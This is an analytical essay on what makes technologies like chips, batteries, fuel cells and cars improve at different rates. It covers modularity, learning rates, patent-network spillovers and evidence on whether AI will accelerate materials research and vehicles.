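About 15 years before he wrote *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2002), the engineer Daniel Whitney studied the design of complex mechanical products with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. His sponsors urged him to copy chip designers' methods, but he argued that physics would prevent this from working.

Chip designers first design and test a small set of basic elements, which takes a great deal of effort, and then combine them by the million. This works because an element behaves the same way in a large system as it does alone. Each one draws almost no power from the one before it, so connecting them barely affects how they behave. Small voltage errors also disappear, because a circuit treats anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a zero.

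Designers of machines that deliver power can't choose parts independently, as chip designers can, because an engine has to match the thing it drives to transfer power efficiently. Whitney calculated that a turbine and propeller as independent as two chip elements would need a turbine the size of a house and a propeller the size of a small kitchen fan. Heat, vibration and wear can involve as much power as the machine's main function, so engineers can't filter them out like electrical noise. A jet engine's rotor has to be balanced to within about one part in ten thousand or it will explode.

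Because weight and space are limited, designers also make single parts do several jobs. A car's automatic transmission case, for example, holds the gears in position, contains the oil, carries the driving load and muffles noise. Using a separate part for each job would make the car heavier and bulkier.

By Whitney's figures, about 300 people could design a microprocessor with 3 million parts in three years. A car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people about four years. An aircraft with 3 million parts took about 5,000 people five years, nearly 28 times as much labour as the microprocessor.

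Whitney writes about how hard products are to design and doesn't measure how fast they improve. But his argument explains why d should be higher for cars than for chips, and why much of the difference is permanent. Chips also become less modular when designers pack too many hot components together, which has been a bigger problem since Dennard scaling ended.

How fast a technology improves depends on more than the amount of power it delivers. A solar farm can deliver as much power as a jet engine, but each panel works largely on its own, and panels have become cheaper much faster than engines have improved.

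### Small, standard products

A 1-gigawatt nuclear plant may be a single reactor, while 1 gigawatt of solar panels is about 2.5 million panels of 400 watts each. The solar manufacturer gets far more chances to find a better method and use it on the next unit.

Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020), in *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, compared the learning rates of energy technologies whose units range from milliwatts to about a gigawatt. Smaller units had higher learning rates, and size accounted for about a third of the variation. Learning rates usually measure how much costs fall with each doubling of total capacity, so they include savings from building bigger units. When they removed that effect by counting doublings in the number of units instead, size still accounted for about a third of the variation.

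Two large technologies, nuclear power and equipment for removing sulphur from power station exhaust, became more expensive with experience, and these extreme cases probably strengthen the correlation. Small products also tend to be simpler. Among devices that consume energy, those with lower unit costs had fewer parts. McNerney and colleagues' model suggests that having fewer parts matters only if a change to one part also affects fewer others.

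Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, explain learning rates by how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation must be customised. They compared 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020). Solar modules have the highest learning rates because they are simple and the same everywhere. Cars and wind turbines have more complex designs. Nuclear plants are very complex and must also be adapted to local rules. Biomass power plants have to suit the local fuel, so a lesson from one plant may be useless at the next.

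In an interview with Roberts, *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt offered a practical test of a technology's complexity, which is whether changing one component forces the designer to change others, and whether the designer knows how. A phone with a larger battery of the same voltage still works, but a wind turbine with much longer blades may fall apart. How much a technology is customised can change. Wind turbines used to vary a lot from site to site, but manufacturers now build most of them on standard platforms and adapt details such as blade coatings.

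Complex manufacturing seems to help technologies improve faster. Schmidt said that unpublished work with Malhotra suggests fast learning needs a fairly complicated manufacturing process, because each step can be improved. A solar module takes hundreds of steps, while a stone axe takes about five and leaves little to optimise. *How quickly can sodium-ion learn?* (2024) found a similar pattern in batteries. Cell assembly and the production of cathode materials, which involve a lot of processing, have high learning rates, while metal foils, which need much less, have the lowest. This comparison covers only a few components, and McNerney and colleagues' model doesn't predict the pattern, because adding steps in that model doesn't raise the long-run rate of improvement.

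A larger problem is that researchers usually know a technology's learning rate before they rate its complexity, so they may choose a rating that fits. Malhotra and Schmidt call for more systematic ways to measure both characteristics. Forecasts for technologies that don't exist yet avoid this problem. According to the blog Live in the Future, Tang, Noll and Schmidt (2026) used three such characteristics and expert interviews to estimate that fusion power plants will have a learning rate of 2 to 8%. Energy models usually assume 8 to 20%. Ten doublings would cut the cost by 40% at a learning rate of 5%, but by 78% at 14%. Neither range can be tested until several fusion plants exist.

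Trade policy can make a standard product behave more like a customised one. Atouife and Jenkins note that if supply chains become local and countries share less knowledge, costs may fall at different rates in different regions.

### Does production lower costs?

Some technologies may also improve faster because people spend more on them or buy more of them.

Benson and Magee found that fields with more inventive effort, as measured by patents, did not improve faster than others. They suggest that each field may depend more on science and on inventions from other fields than on its own work, but also that patents may be a poor measure of effort. Even if they are right, their result compares different fields, so chip makers could still have slowed their own progress by cutting research.

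Whether demand matters depends on what causes the experience curve. Nordhaus (2014), as cited in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, showed that separating learning from progress that would have happened anyway is a basic statistical problem. Suppose research lowers a product's cost and price by 5% a year, and production experience contributes nothing. If sales would grow by 10% a year at constant prices, and each 1% cut in price adds 2% to sales, production grows by about 20% a year. Plotting cost against cumulative production would then give a neat experience curve with a learning rate of 16%, though the true rate is zero.

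The same review cites two studies of factors that experience curves leave out. Sinclair and others (2000) found that research and development was important in cutting costs at a large chemicals producer. Funk and Magee (2015) studied technologies that improved rapidly before anyone produced them commercially, so experience in production can't explain the improvement. The early fall in the modelled cost of fuel cells is similar.

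The best evidence that increasing production lowers costs is still the wartime study by Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer. Governments ordered weapons because they were at war, not because weapons had become cheaper, so reverse causation is much less of a problem. In the study, production experience and a time trend each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs. That split may not apply to consumer products, because wartime factories had unusual urgency and guaranteed buyers.

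How much of the price fall comes from production and how much from a time trend matters most when production growth slows. If doublings of lithium-ion production start taking five years, then under Wright's law the price would fall by 4.4% a year, down from about 12%. If half of the earlier fall was a time trend that continues, the price would fall by about 8% a year.

Governments therefore have reason to support both research and sales. According to an Environmental Defense Fund brief on work from Jessika Trancik's lab, research can keep lowering costs long after a technology has found buyers.

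### Which causes can change

Chips improved quickly because their parts are nearly independent and shrinking them improved several things at once. Some of this advantage was lost when voltages stopped falling in the mid-2000s. Computing per watt had been rising with the cube of the reduction in transistor size, but after that it rose only in direct proportion, so A fell from 3 to 1.

A battery has no equivalent of the transistor to shrink, and its parts depend closely on each other. If a new electrode material reacts badly with the liquid electrolyte, for example, engineers have to change both. These limits explain why energy density improves slowly. But cells are small, standard and complicated to make, which helps explain why their price fell so much faster. Designers of grid storage also have less need than carmakers to make one part do several jobs.

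Fuel cells share some of these advantages, since a stack consists of hundreds of identical small cells. Their main technical problem is that improving platinum use, efficiency or durability often makes one of the others worse, though a better catalyst could weaken this tradeoff. Fuel cells also lack buyers. That isn't a physical limit, and governments could change it, but the vehicles would also need hydrogen stations, which have to be built one site at a time.

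Cars are the hardest to improve quickly because, although they are mass-produced, they carry a lot of power in a small space and their engines can't keep getting bigger. Carmakers can't remove those limits, but they can replace the engine, which is subject to the worst of them. An electric car still has to be light, safe and compact, but its most expensive part, the battery, is made of small standard cells that battery makers can keep improving without redesigning the rest of the car.

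## Whether progress in one technology speeds up its neighbours

A battery can't shrink the way a transistor can, but a fast-improving technology might still help a slow one by supplying knowledge, equipment or customers. Solar manufacturers took wafers and furnaces from the chip industry, and makers of phones and laptops bought lithium-ion cells when the cells were too expensive for cars. Such examples leave out the technologies that gained nothing from a fast-improving neighbour. A fairer test is to check, across many fields, whether those with fast-growing neighbours grow faster themselves.

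### Patents and their neighbours

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tested whether progress in one technology speeds up its neighbours, using nearly 10 million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017. They sorted the patents into about 650 domains by the patent office's classification. For every year from 1947, they calculated how each domain's citations divided among all the domains. If battery patents often cite chemistry patents, for example, battery inventors have probably drawn on chemistry.

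They then measured each domain's neighbour growth, which is the average growth in patenting of the other domains it cites, weighted by how often it cites them. If 60% of a domain's outside citations go to a field growing at 10% a year and 40% to a field growing at 5%, its neighbour growth is 8% a year.

Domains whose neighbours grew quickly between 2000 and 2010 also tended to grow quickly themselves. The same correlation appears in other decades and over periods of one, five and ten years, and it has tended to strengthen over time. To test whether the method produced the correlation, Pichler and colleagues rewired the network 1,000 times, keeping the strength of each domain's links but pointing them at random domains. The average correlation fell to about zero, so the correlation depends on which fields a domain cites.

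### Two technologies, with and without links

To explain the pattern, Pichler and colleagues assume that a domain produces new knowledge from its own research effort and from the existing knowledge it draws on. In the long run, this gives

g_i = α·λ_i + β·(W_i1·g_1 + W_i2·g_2 + …)

Here g_i is the growth rate of knowledge in domain i, λ_i is the growth rate of its research effort, and W_i1 is the share of domain i's citations that go to domain 1. Each domain's shares include its citations to itself and add up to 1. The constant α measures how strongly new knowledge depends on research effort, and β measures how strongly it depends on existing knowledge.

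The paper's example has two technologies, with α and β both 0.5. Research effort grows by 2% a year in the first and 5% in the second. If each technology draws only on its own knowledge, that knowledge grows at the same rates. If each makes half its citations to the other, the rates become 2.75% and 4.25%. The slower technology gains 0.75 percentage points and the faster one loses the same amount, because half of the knowledge the faster one uses now comes from a field where knowledge grows more slowly.

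This loss arises because the shares are assumed to add up to 1, so any knowledge a technology draws from its neighbour replaces some of its own. If each technology instead kept the full use of its own knowledge and also drew on its neighbour's half as strongly, the same research effort would give rates of 6% and 8%, and both would gain. The example therefore doesn't show whether links between technologies raise the overall rate of progress.

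If two technologies are linked, faster growth in research on the slower one also speeds up its neighbour. When research effort in the slower technology grows by 4% a year instead of 2%, its growth rate rises from 2.75% to 4.25%, and its neighbour's rises from 4.25% to 4.75%. The neighbour gets a quarter of the combined increase without any extra research of its own.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a different model. Each simulated technology grows until it saturates, and a stalled one can start growing again when others have developed far enough. Speeding up only one technology lowered the overall level of development, and fast growth combined with slow diffusion made the whole group stall early. The two models give different results because they are based on different assumptions, so data are needed to settle the question.

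### Estimates and forecasts

Pichler and colleagues fitted the model to the patent record and estimated β at 0.85 for growth over one year and 0.94 for growth over ten. These figures include both the influence of a domain's neighbours and its dependence on its own knowledge. If a domain makes half its citations to itself and its neighbours grow one percentage point faster, it grows about 0.7 points faster with a β of 0.85 and about 0.9 points faster with a β of 0.94.

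The link is still very strong, and this makes long-run predictions sensitive to small changes in β. The effect of a general rise in research effort is proportional to 1/(1 − β), which is about 7 when β is 0.85 and 17 when β is 0.94.

The network model was also tested by using data up to 2002 to predict how many patents each domain would produce in every year to 2017. Its average error was 20 percentage points lower than that of standard models that use only a domain's own history. It did better in 63% of domains but significantly worse in 18%. Given the neighbours' actual future growth, which no real forecaster would have, the model cut the average error by 28 points.

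These results are good evidence that linked fields grow at similar rates, but weaker evidence that progress in one field speeds up another. All the forecasts start from 2002, so they cover a single period. The 20-point gain comes from blending a domain's typical growth with that of fields up to three citation steps away. Averaging noisy growth rates over similar fields would probably improve forecasts even if none of the fields influenced the others.

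### Upstream and downstream

Timing and direction can help distinguish influence between fields from coincidence. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, used citations from 1975 to 1994 to measure how much each field drew on every other, and after how many years. They then predicted each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004 using only the patents produced in the previous ten years by the fields it cites. For instance, a 1990 patent counted towards a field's 1997 prediction, weighted by how often that field had typically cited seven-year-old patents.

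In one example, nuclear and X-ray technology and chemical coatings had similar numbers of patents in the decade to 1984. Nuclear and X-ray technology drew heavily on electrical measurement, while chemical coatings drew heavily on a miscellaneous group of chemicals. That group grew much faster than electrical measurement over the following decade. After 1995, chemical coatings grew twice as much as nuclear and X-ray technology.

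Across 36 broad fields, upstream patenting accounted for 55% of the variation in the number of patents. Much of this reflects large fields staying large. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared each field with its own average and removed changes common to all fields, the figure fell to 14%. In this comparison, a 10% rise in the patenting predicted from upstream fields was associated with a rise in actual patenting of about 8.5% in the broad fields and 3 to 4% in 353 narrower ones.

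The test was also run in reverse, using growth in the fields that cite a technology to predict its patenting. Growth in the fields it cites accounted for most of the predictive power. If a surge in demand had lifted the whole cluster of fields together, the two should have predicted its patenting about equally well. This is the best evidence in these studies that influence runs from cited fields to the technologies that cite them.

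Progress in one technology seems to speed up mainly closely related ones. Only the ten most important upstream patent classes had a clear effect, and more than half of the citations to those ten stayed within the same broad category, such as chemicals. On this evidence, rapid progress in chips should help technologies that use a lot of electronics but do little directly for those whose patents rarely cite chip patents.

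The results also depended on keeping at least some computer and communication fields in the data. Computing may speed up neighbouring technologies more than most fields do. But computing also boomed after 1995, and the results may partly reflect that boom.

### How long the help lasts

*A new mapping of technological interdependence* (Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini, 2023) measures how close technological fields are by comparing the wording of patent abstracts as well as by counting citations. It uses 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021, in 128 fields. In its basic estimate, a 1% rise in inventive output in fields with similarly worded abstracts was associated with a 0.54% rise in a field's own output.

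Part of this effect came from common causes. Allowing for shocks that hit every field but affect some more than others reduced the 0.54% to 0.22%. In a separate test that took account of a field's own accumulated patents and the inventors and companies working in it, the figure was 0.12%. The effect turned slightly negative when random scores replaced the similarity scores, as one would hope.

They then found the year in which each field's neighbours had their biggest jump in output and followed the field for the next ten years. Over the whole period from 1976, they found no systematic response. From 1995 onwards, the field's output rose within five years, and then the effect faded. When the jump was in how well connected a field was to the others, the response took more than five years to appear but lasted longer.

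This fits poorly with Pichler and colleagues' model, in which faster growth in neighbouring fields permanently raises a field's own growth rate. On this evidence, a breakthrough in a neighbouring field would justify forecasting a few years of faster improvement in batteries, but not a lasting increase in their growth rate. Even that may be too optimistic, because Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues found no appreciable response when they identified the jumps from citations instead of wording.

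### More patents, better products?

All three studies measure patents, not the price and performance that buyers care about. Benson and Magee found that fields with more patents did not reliably improve faster. They also tested whether technologies that borrowed more from other domains improved faster. Across 28 technologies, the share of citations that went to other domains had almost no correlation with the improvement rate (0.11, p = 0.57).

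Their measure treats borrowing from all fields alike, so a technology that draws on chips scores the same as one that draws equally on hand tools. A better test would compare a technology's improvement rate with those of the fields it cites. Pichler and colleagues list the link between patent networks and falling costs as a subject for future research.

Patent categories can also be too broad to show the spillovers that matter here. In the classification Pichler and colleagues used, batteries and fuel cells share one domain, and solar cells fall mostly in the same domain as chips. What solar manufacturers learned from chip makers therefore counts as the domain's own knowledge, and the neighbour measure leaves it out.

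### What lithium-ion batteries borrowed

Case histories can show directly how progress in one technology helps another. In *How has external knowledge contributed to lithium-ion batteries for the energy transition?*, Stephan, Anadon and Hoffmann used published histories and interviews with ten inventors and industry experts, including two Nobel laureates, to trace the main advances in lithium-ion cells.

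| Advance | Where the knowledge or equipment came from |
|---|---|
| Electrode that takes in and releases ions without breaking up | Superconductors, sodium-sulphur batteries |
| Lithium cobalt oxide electrode | Solid-state physics, materials for computer memory |
| Graphite electrode | Materials science, physical chemistry, heat storage |
| Lithium manganese oxide electrode | Crystallography, another type of battery, computer memory, geology |
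| Mass production of electrodes | Coating lines for magnetic tape |
| Continuous mixing of electrode paste | Printing-ink production |

The cobalt oxide electrode is the clearest case of computing research helping batteries. John Goodenough had studied oxides for computer memory at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, with funding from the US Air Force. The government asked him to monitor Ford's battery research, which made him want to work on energy. The laboratory had to stick to computers, so he moved to Oxford. There, a student's work on layered oxides reminded him of his earlier research on the magnetic properties of lithium cobalt oxide, and in 1980 he and Koichi Mizushima reported that it worked as a battery electrode. Computing contributed knowledge of a material, which had little to do with how quickly transistors were shrinking.

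Battery manufacturing has also borrowed from less obviously related industries. As compact discs replaced cassettes, Sony used its idle machines for coating tape with magnetic paste to coat battery electrodes. The Swiss company Leclanché later bought a former BASF tape factory in Germany for the same purpose. Bühler, another Swiss company, adapted its ink-making process to batteries as people began to read more on screens.

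Batteries gained in these cases because digital technology was putting neighbouring industries out of business, which left machines and skilled workers to spare. Pichler and colleagues' measure would count a shrinking neighbour as slowing progress in batteries.

Stephan and colleagues picked successful advances and traced their origins, so their study can't show how often similar contacts led nowhere. They also describe how the oil crisis of the 1970s led Exxon, Ford and several universities to take up battery research at about the same time. A common cause like this could have raised patenting in several energy fields at once, and those patents would have cited one another, even if no field had sped up another.

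Stephan, Bening and colleagues found that battery customers, the companies that build lithium-ion cells into products such as cars, phones and computers, played the most decisive part in developing and spreading knowledge about the cells. Electronics companies therefore probably brought demand and knowledge at the same time, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed.

Battery technologies may benefit most from progress in other batteries. In *Knowledge interdependencies between lithium- and sodium-ion battery chemistries*, Hemmelder, Panda and colleagues (2026) classified more than 15,000 patent families by chemistry and found that knowledge flowed continuously from lithium-ion to the younger sodium-ion cells. Some lithium-ion chemistries drew more on other chemistries than on their own earlier patents. They conclude that forecasters should not treat battery chemistries as fully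 independent, and that countries are unlikely to succeed by skipping straight to a new chemistry without experience of the old one.

Comparable histories of fuel cells and engines that estimate how much they owe to computing are hard to find. The nearest evidence covers manufacturing more broadly. In *Get With the Program*, Branstetter, Drev and Kwon (2015) studied 229 companies in four industries outside electronics and information technology between 1981 and 2005. Software became more important to these companies' inventions, and those that relied on it more got more patents for their research spending. This may be because better-run companies adopt software sooner, and more patents don't necessarily mean better engines.

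### General-purpose technologies

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that is useful in many industries, keeps improving for a long time, and makes research in the industries that use it more productive. Their examples were the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) notes that only a handful of technologies have met this standard.

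In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, progress in each industry encourages progress in the other. Better chips make it worthwhile for a carmaker to design electronic controls, and the carmaker's orders make it worthwhile to design better chips. But neither industry receives all the benefit that its investment brings to the other, so both tend to invest too little, and each may wait for the other to move first. Even when a neighbouring technology improves quickly, the slower industry still has to invest to make use of it.

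The technologies that drive progress in others change over time. *Technology networks* traces groups of fields that contribute to one another in loops, and finds that the main drivers were chemistry and metallurgy in the 1980s and electricity in the twenty-first century.

The gains can take a long time to arrive. Commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper on the dynamo and the computer. Many factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, so that engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings. Manufacturing productivity grew much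 faster in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995 and by nearly 3% a year over the next decade, before slowing again. The faster growth began at about the time when Fronzetti Colladon and colleagues first detect a response to neighbours' inventions. Computers could have contributed to both, though other things also changed in the 1990s, including a sharp rise in patenting.

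Productivity is a broader measure than the price of a battery, but the reason for the delay applies to both. A battery maker can't benefit from cheaper computing until someone redesigns a process or product around it. If that takes decades, as it did in factories, studies that follow a field for only ten years after a breakthrough in a neighbouring one would miss much of the effect.

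## Whether AI will speed up batteries, fuel cells and vehicles

AI is improving faster than any neighbouring field these technologies have had. Altman wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which is k = 2.3, more than six times the rate of Moore's law. The patent evidence suggests that a fast-improving field mostly speeds up closely related fields, and perhaps only for a few years. But AI may differ from earlier neighbours because it can do some of the research and labour in any field, including fields that never cite a computing patent.

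### Cheap labour along the whole supply chain

Altman (2021) argued that AI will make goods cheaper because labour is the main cost at many levels of the supply chain. His example is a house that robots build on land the buyer owns, using solar power and materials that they mine and refine on site. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, which would also be cheap if other robots made them.

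Cheaper labour alone could not sustain the price falls Altman imagines, a halving every two years "for decades". About two-thirds of American GDP goes to labour. If all labour became free and every other cost stayed the same, the average price would fall by two-thirds, or about 1.6 halvings. At Altman's pace, that would take a little over three years. After that, prices could keep falling only if machines, energy and materials also kept getting cheaper.

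The writer Dave Karpf objected that labour isn't what makes Altman's examples expensive. In *Let's tap the brakes on this A.I. hype-train*, he blames high city house prices on zoning rules, short-term rentals and wealthy investors, and points out that American tuition kept rising although professors' salaries did not. Altman partly concedes the point about land, since he assumes that private land will roughly double in value in a decade. The objection is weaker for batteries and cars, which factories mass-produce and ship around the world.

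Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe how robots might come to build more robots in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching and listening to a task through a phone and giving advice. They estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, as a one-time gain, because each worker would produce twice as much, firms would be three times better run, and the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs.

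In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI, the stock could double in about a year. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, an interview with the physicist Damon Binder, gives a similar figure for a whole economy with free labour, based on tables of what each industry buys from the others.

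After that, experience makes robots cheaper, and cheaper robots multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Their figure for the economy as a whole is three, equivalent to a learning rate of about 21%, which is similar to that of solar panels and lithium-ion cells. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings would then take about four and a half years. They exclude the much faster rate of Moore's law from their central range because it is "famously an outlier". Even this forecast of explosive growth therefore relies on an ordinary experience curve and very fast growth in production, rather than on robots improving like chips.

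### The slowest necessary step

Suppose a battery project takes ten years, and laboratory testing takes up seven of them. If AI makes everything else instant, the project still takes seven years, so it is only about 1.4 times faster. For the project to take one year, testing would also have to become seven times faster.

Economists call such a step a weak link. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the idea to whole economies. As industries automate, their products get cheaper and make up a smaller share of spending, so the economy's growth depends more and more on whatever is essential but hard to improve. They show that the same effect in research can prevent explosive growth, even if AI does much of the work. The arithmetic is the same as the product-of-parts calculation for cars, with tasks in place of parts.

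Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on it. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With σ at 0.5 and s at 30%, this gives 1.4, the same as in the battery project. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 and count a third of the economy as cognitive work. Perfect automation of all that work then raises output by only 18%.

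That figure is sensitive to σ. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so office workers whose jobs disappear don't take other work. Davidson and Hadshar assume those workers move to manual jobs, which explains some of the gap between 18% and tenfold.

Jones and Tonetti model two scenarios in which automation spreads over time. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040, because its author expects AI to be more general, and automation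 to come earlier, than Jones does. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) reports forecasts of the extra annual growth from AI that range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

Both sides agree that growth can explode once machines do every essential task. They disagree about how soon that will happen and how much AI will achieve before then. Weak links in the economy also need not be weak links in a particular industry. Coey (2025) points out that AI could transform broad sectors even if total growth is slow. Batteries, for example, could get much cheaper while care homes and schools hold down GDP growth.

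### Weak links in the laboratory

A model of research itself is more useful for batteries and fuel cells. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into tasks done by people and tasks done by machines. People account for about two-thirds of research spending, and equipment, buildings and materials for the rest. In his main example, if AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, research speeds up by a factor of 1 divided by the square of the other tasks' share of spending. If the tasks AI took over made up 30% of a laboratory's spending, research would go about twice as fast. This is more than the 1.4-fold speed-up in the battery project because the laboratory can spend the money it saves on more experiments.

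The middle column below gives Jones's upper limits, which assume that all equipment also becomes infinitely productive. The last column applies the same formula to a laboratory whose equipment and materials don't improve.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest speed-up, perfect equipment | Greatest speed-up, equipment unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 1.4 times |
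| 50% | 9 times | 2.3 times |
| 90% | 225 times | 6.3 times |
| 100% | no limit | 9 times |

The strength of the bottleneck is an assumption, and Jones thinks researchers could measure it field by field. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modest ones in fields that depend on experiments, such as drug development. Battery and fuel cell research also depends mostly on experiments. These are initial speed-ups, and they shrink over time if ideas get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips.

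Some tests are slow because they measure slow processes. A truck fuel cell has to last 25,000 hours, which is nearly three years of continuous running. Running a hundred cells at once gives more data but doesn't shorten the three years. Engineers therefore use harsher conditions to wear cells out sooner, then have to work out how well the results predict normal use.

AI has already sped up lifetime testing for batteries. Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, tested 124 lithium iron phosphate cells that lasted between 150 and 2,300 charging cycles. Using data from only the first 100 cycles, their model predicted each cell's lifetime with an error of about 9%. Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) then used early prediction to search 224 ways of fast-charging a cell in 16 days, when testing them all to the end would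 have taken more than 500. This made the slowest step 30 times faster, but for one kind of cell that the training data covered well. A new chemistry may fail in ways that the training data don't contain.

### New materials: predicted, made and sold

Claims about AI and materials often blur the difference between predicting a material, making it and selling something that contains it.

The best-known work on prediction is Google DeepMind's GNoME, described in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023). The team trained a neural network to estimate the energy of a crystal. Their system proposed new crystals, often by swapping elements in known ones, and the network picked out those likely to be stable. The team then checked these choices with quantum-mechanical calculations and used the results to train the network further. They found 381,000 new crystals that,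 according to the calculations, would not break down into other known compounds. They flagged 528 as possible lithium-ion conductors, which might be useful in batteries. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals, which is good evidence that many of the predictions are right.

Besides being stable, a battery material must let ions through, not degrade in contact with the other parts of the cell, and be cheap to make by the tonne. The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the GNoME list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds contained scarce radioactive elements.

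The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California tried to automate the next stage. Software chooses the recipes, and robots mix the powders, heat them and identify the product with X-rays. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as novel.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked each product and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predictions assumed that each element has its own positions in the crystal. In real crystals, elements often share positions, and about two-thirds of the supposed successes were probably known compounds of this disordered kind. The automated X-ray analysis missed the difference. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that a person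 could analyse the samples better but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. The robots made powders without help, but the system could not reliably identify what they had made.

In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or findings of a paper that seemed to follow AI's effects from discovery to products, and asked for the paper's removal. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported in the November 2024 paper that an AI tool led scientists in a large company's materials laboratory to discover 44% more materials, file 39% more patents and produce 17% more new product prototypes. Those figures are unusable, but that is not evidence that AI fails to help. No study of comparable scope seems to have replaced the paper.

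Smaller studies have produced working cells. Ju Li's group at MIT combined AI models with robots that make and test catalysts (*A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery*, 2025). Over three months the system explored more than 900 chemistries and ran about 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst, a mixture of eight elements, gave 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. But palladium is expensive, which makes a large gain per dollar easier to achieve. The cell also ran on dissolved formate salt rather than the hydrogen that fuel-cell vehicles use, so the result doesn't carry over directly to trucks.

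Chibueze Amanchukwu's group at the University of Chicago (2025) looked for better electrolyte solvents for lithium-metal batteries. Their model started with 58 measurements and a list of a million possible solvents. In each of seven rounds, it proposed about ten to make and test, then used the results to improve its next choices. This greatly reduced the number of experiments needed. Four of the solvents performed about as well as the best existing ones, but none was much better.

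Products are much harder to find than predictions. Some battery start-ups advertise electrolytes that they designed with AI, and these may be the first such materials to reach many customers, but they have had no visible effect on battery prices. It is also early, since the lithium cobalt oxide electrode took 11 years to get from the laboratory to the market. At that pace, a material predicted in 2023 would reach buyers in about 2034. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) counts materials science among the fields where AI has made breakthroughs. That is fair for prediction, but battery buyers have not yet seen a noticeable benefit.

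### Hours saved and experiments waiting

Surveys of scientists fit the weak-link account fairly well. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, asked 637 American and British scientists about their use of AI. They said it saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

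If scientists put all seven hours of a 40-hour week back into research, they would get about 20% more done, which is useful but far from the pace at which AI itself is improving. The figures are the scientists' own estimates, and two of the three organisations behind the study belong to a company that sells AI. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, since a laboratory with more ideas can pick better ones to test.

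Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman discusses two AI systems for biomedical research that took hours to do reading, hypothesis forming and data interpretation that usually take a team weeks or months. Blekhman argues that this has not made science faster yet.

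### Driverless cars

AI has changed vehicles more than any other physical product. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and became a separate company in 2016. It opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and later in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026).

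Fortune also reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo analysed its own record, but injury crashes are common enough for a difference that large to be convincing. Fatal crashes are too rare for a precise comparison. American drivers have roughly one per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three over that distance.

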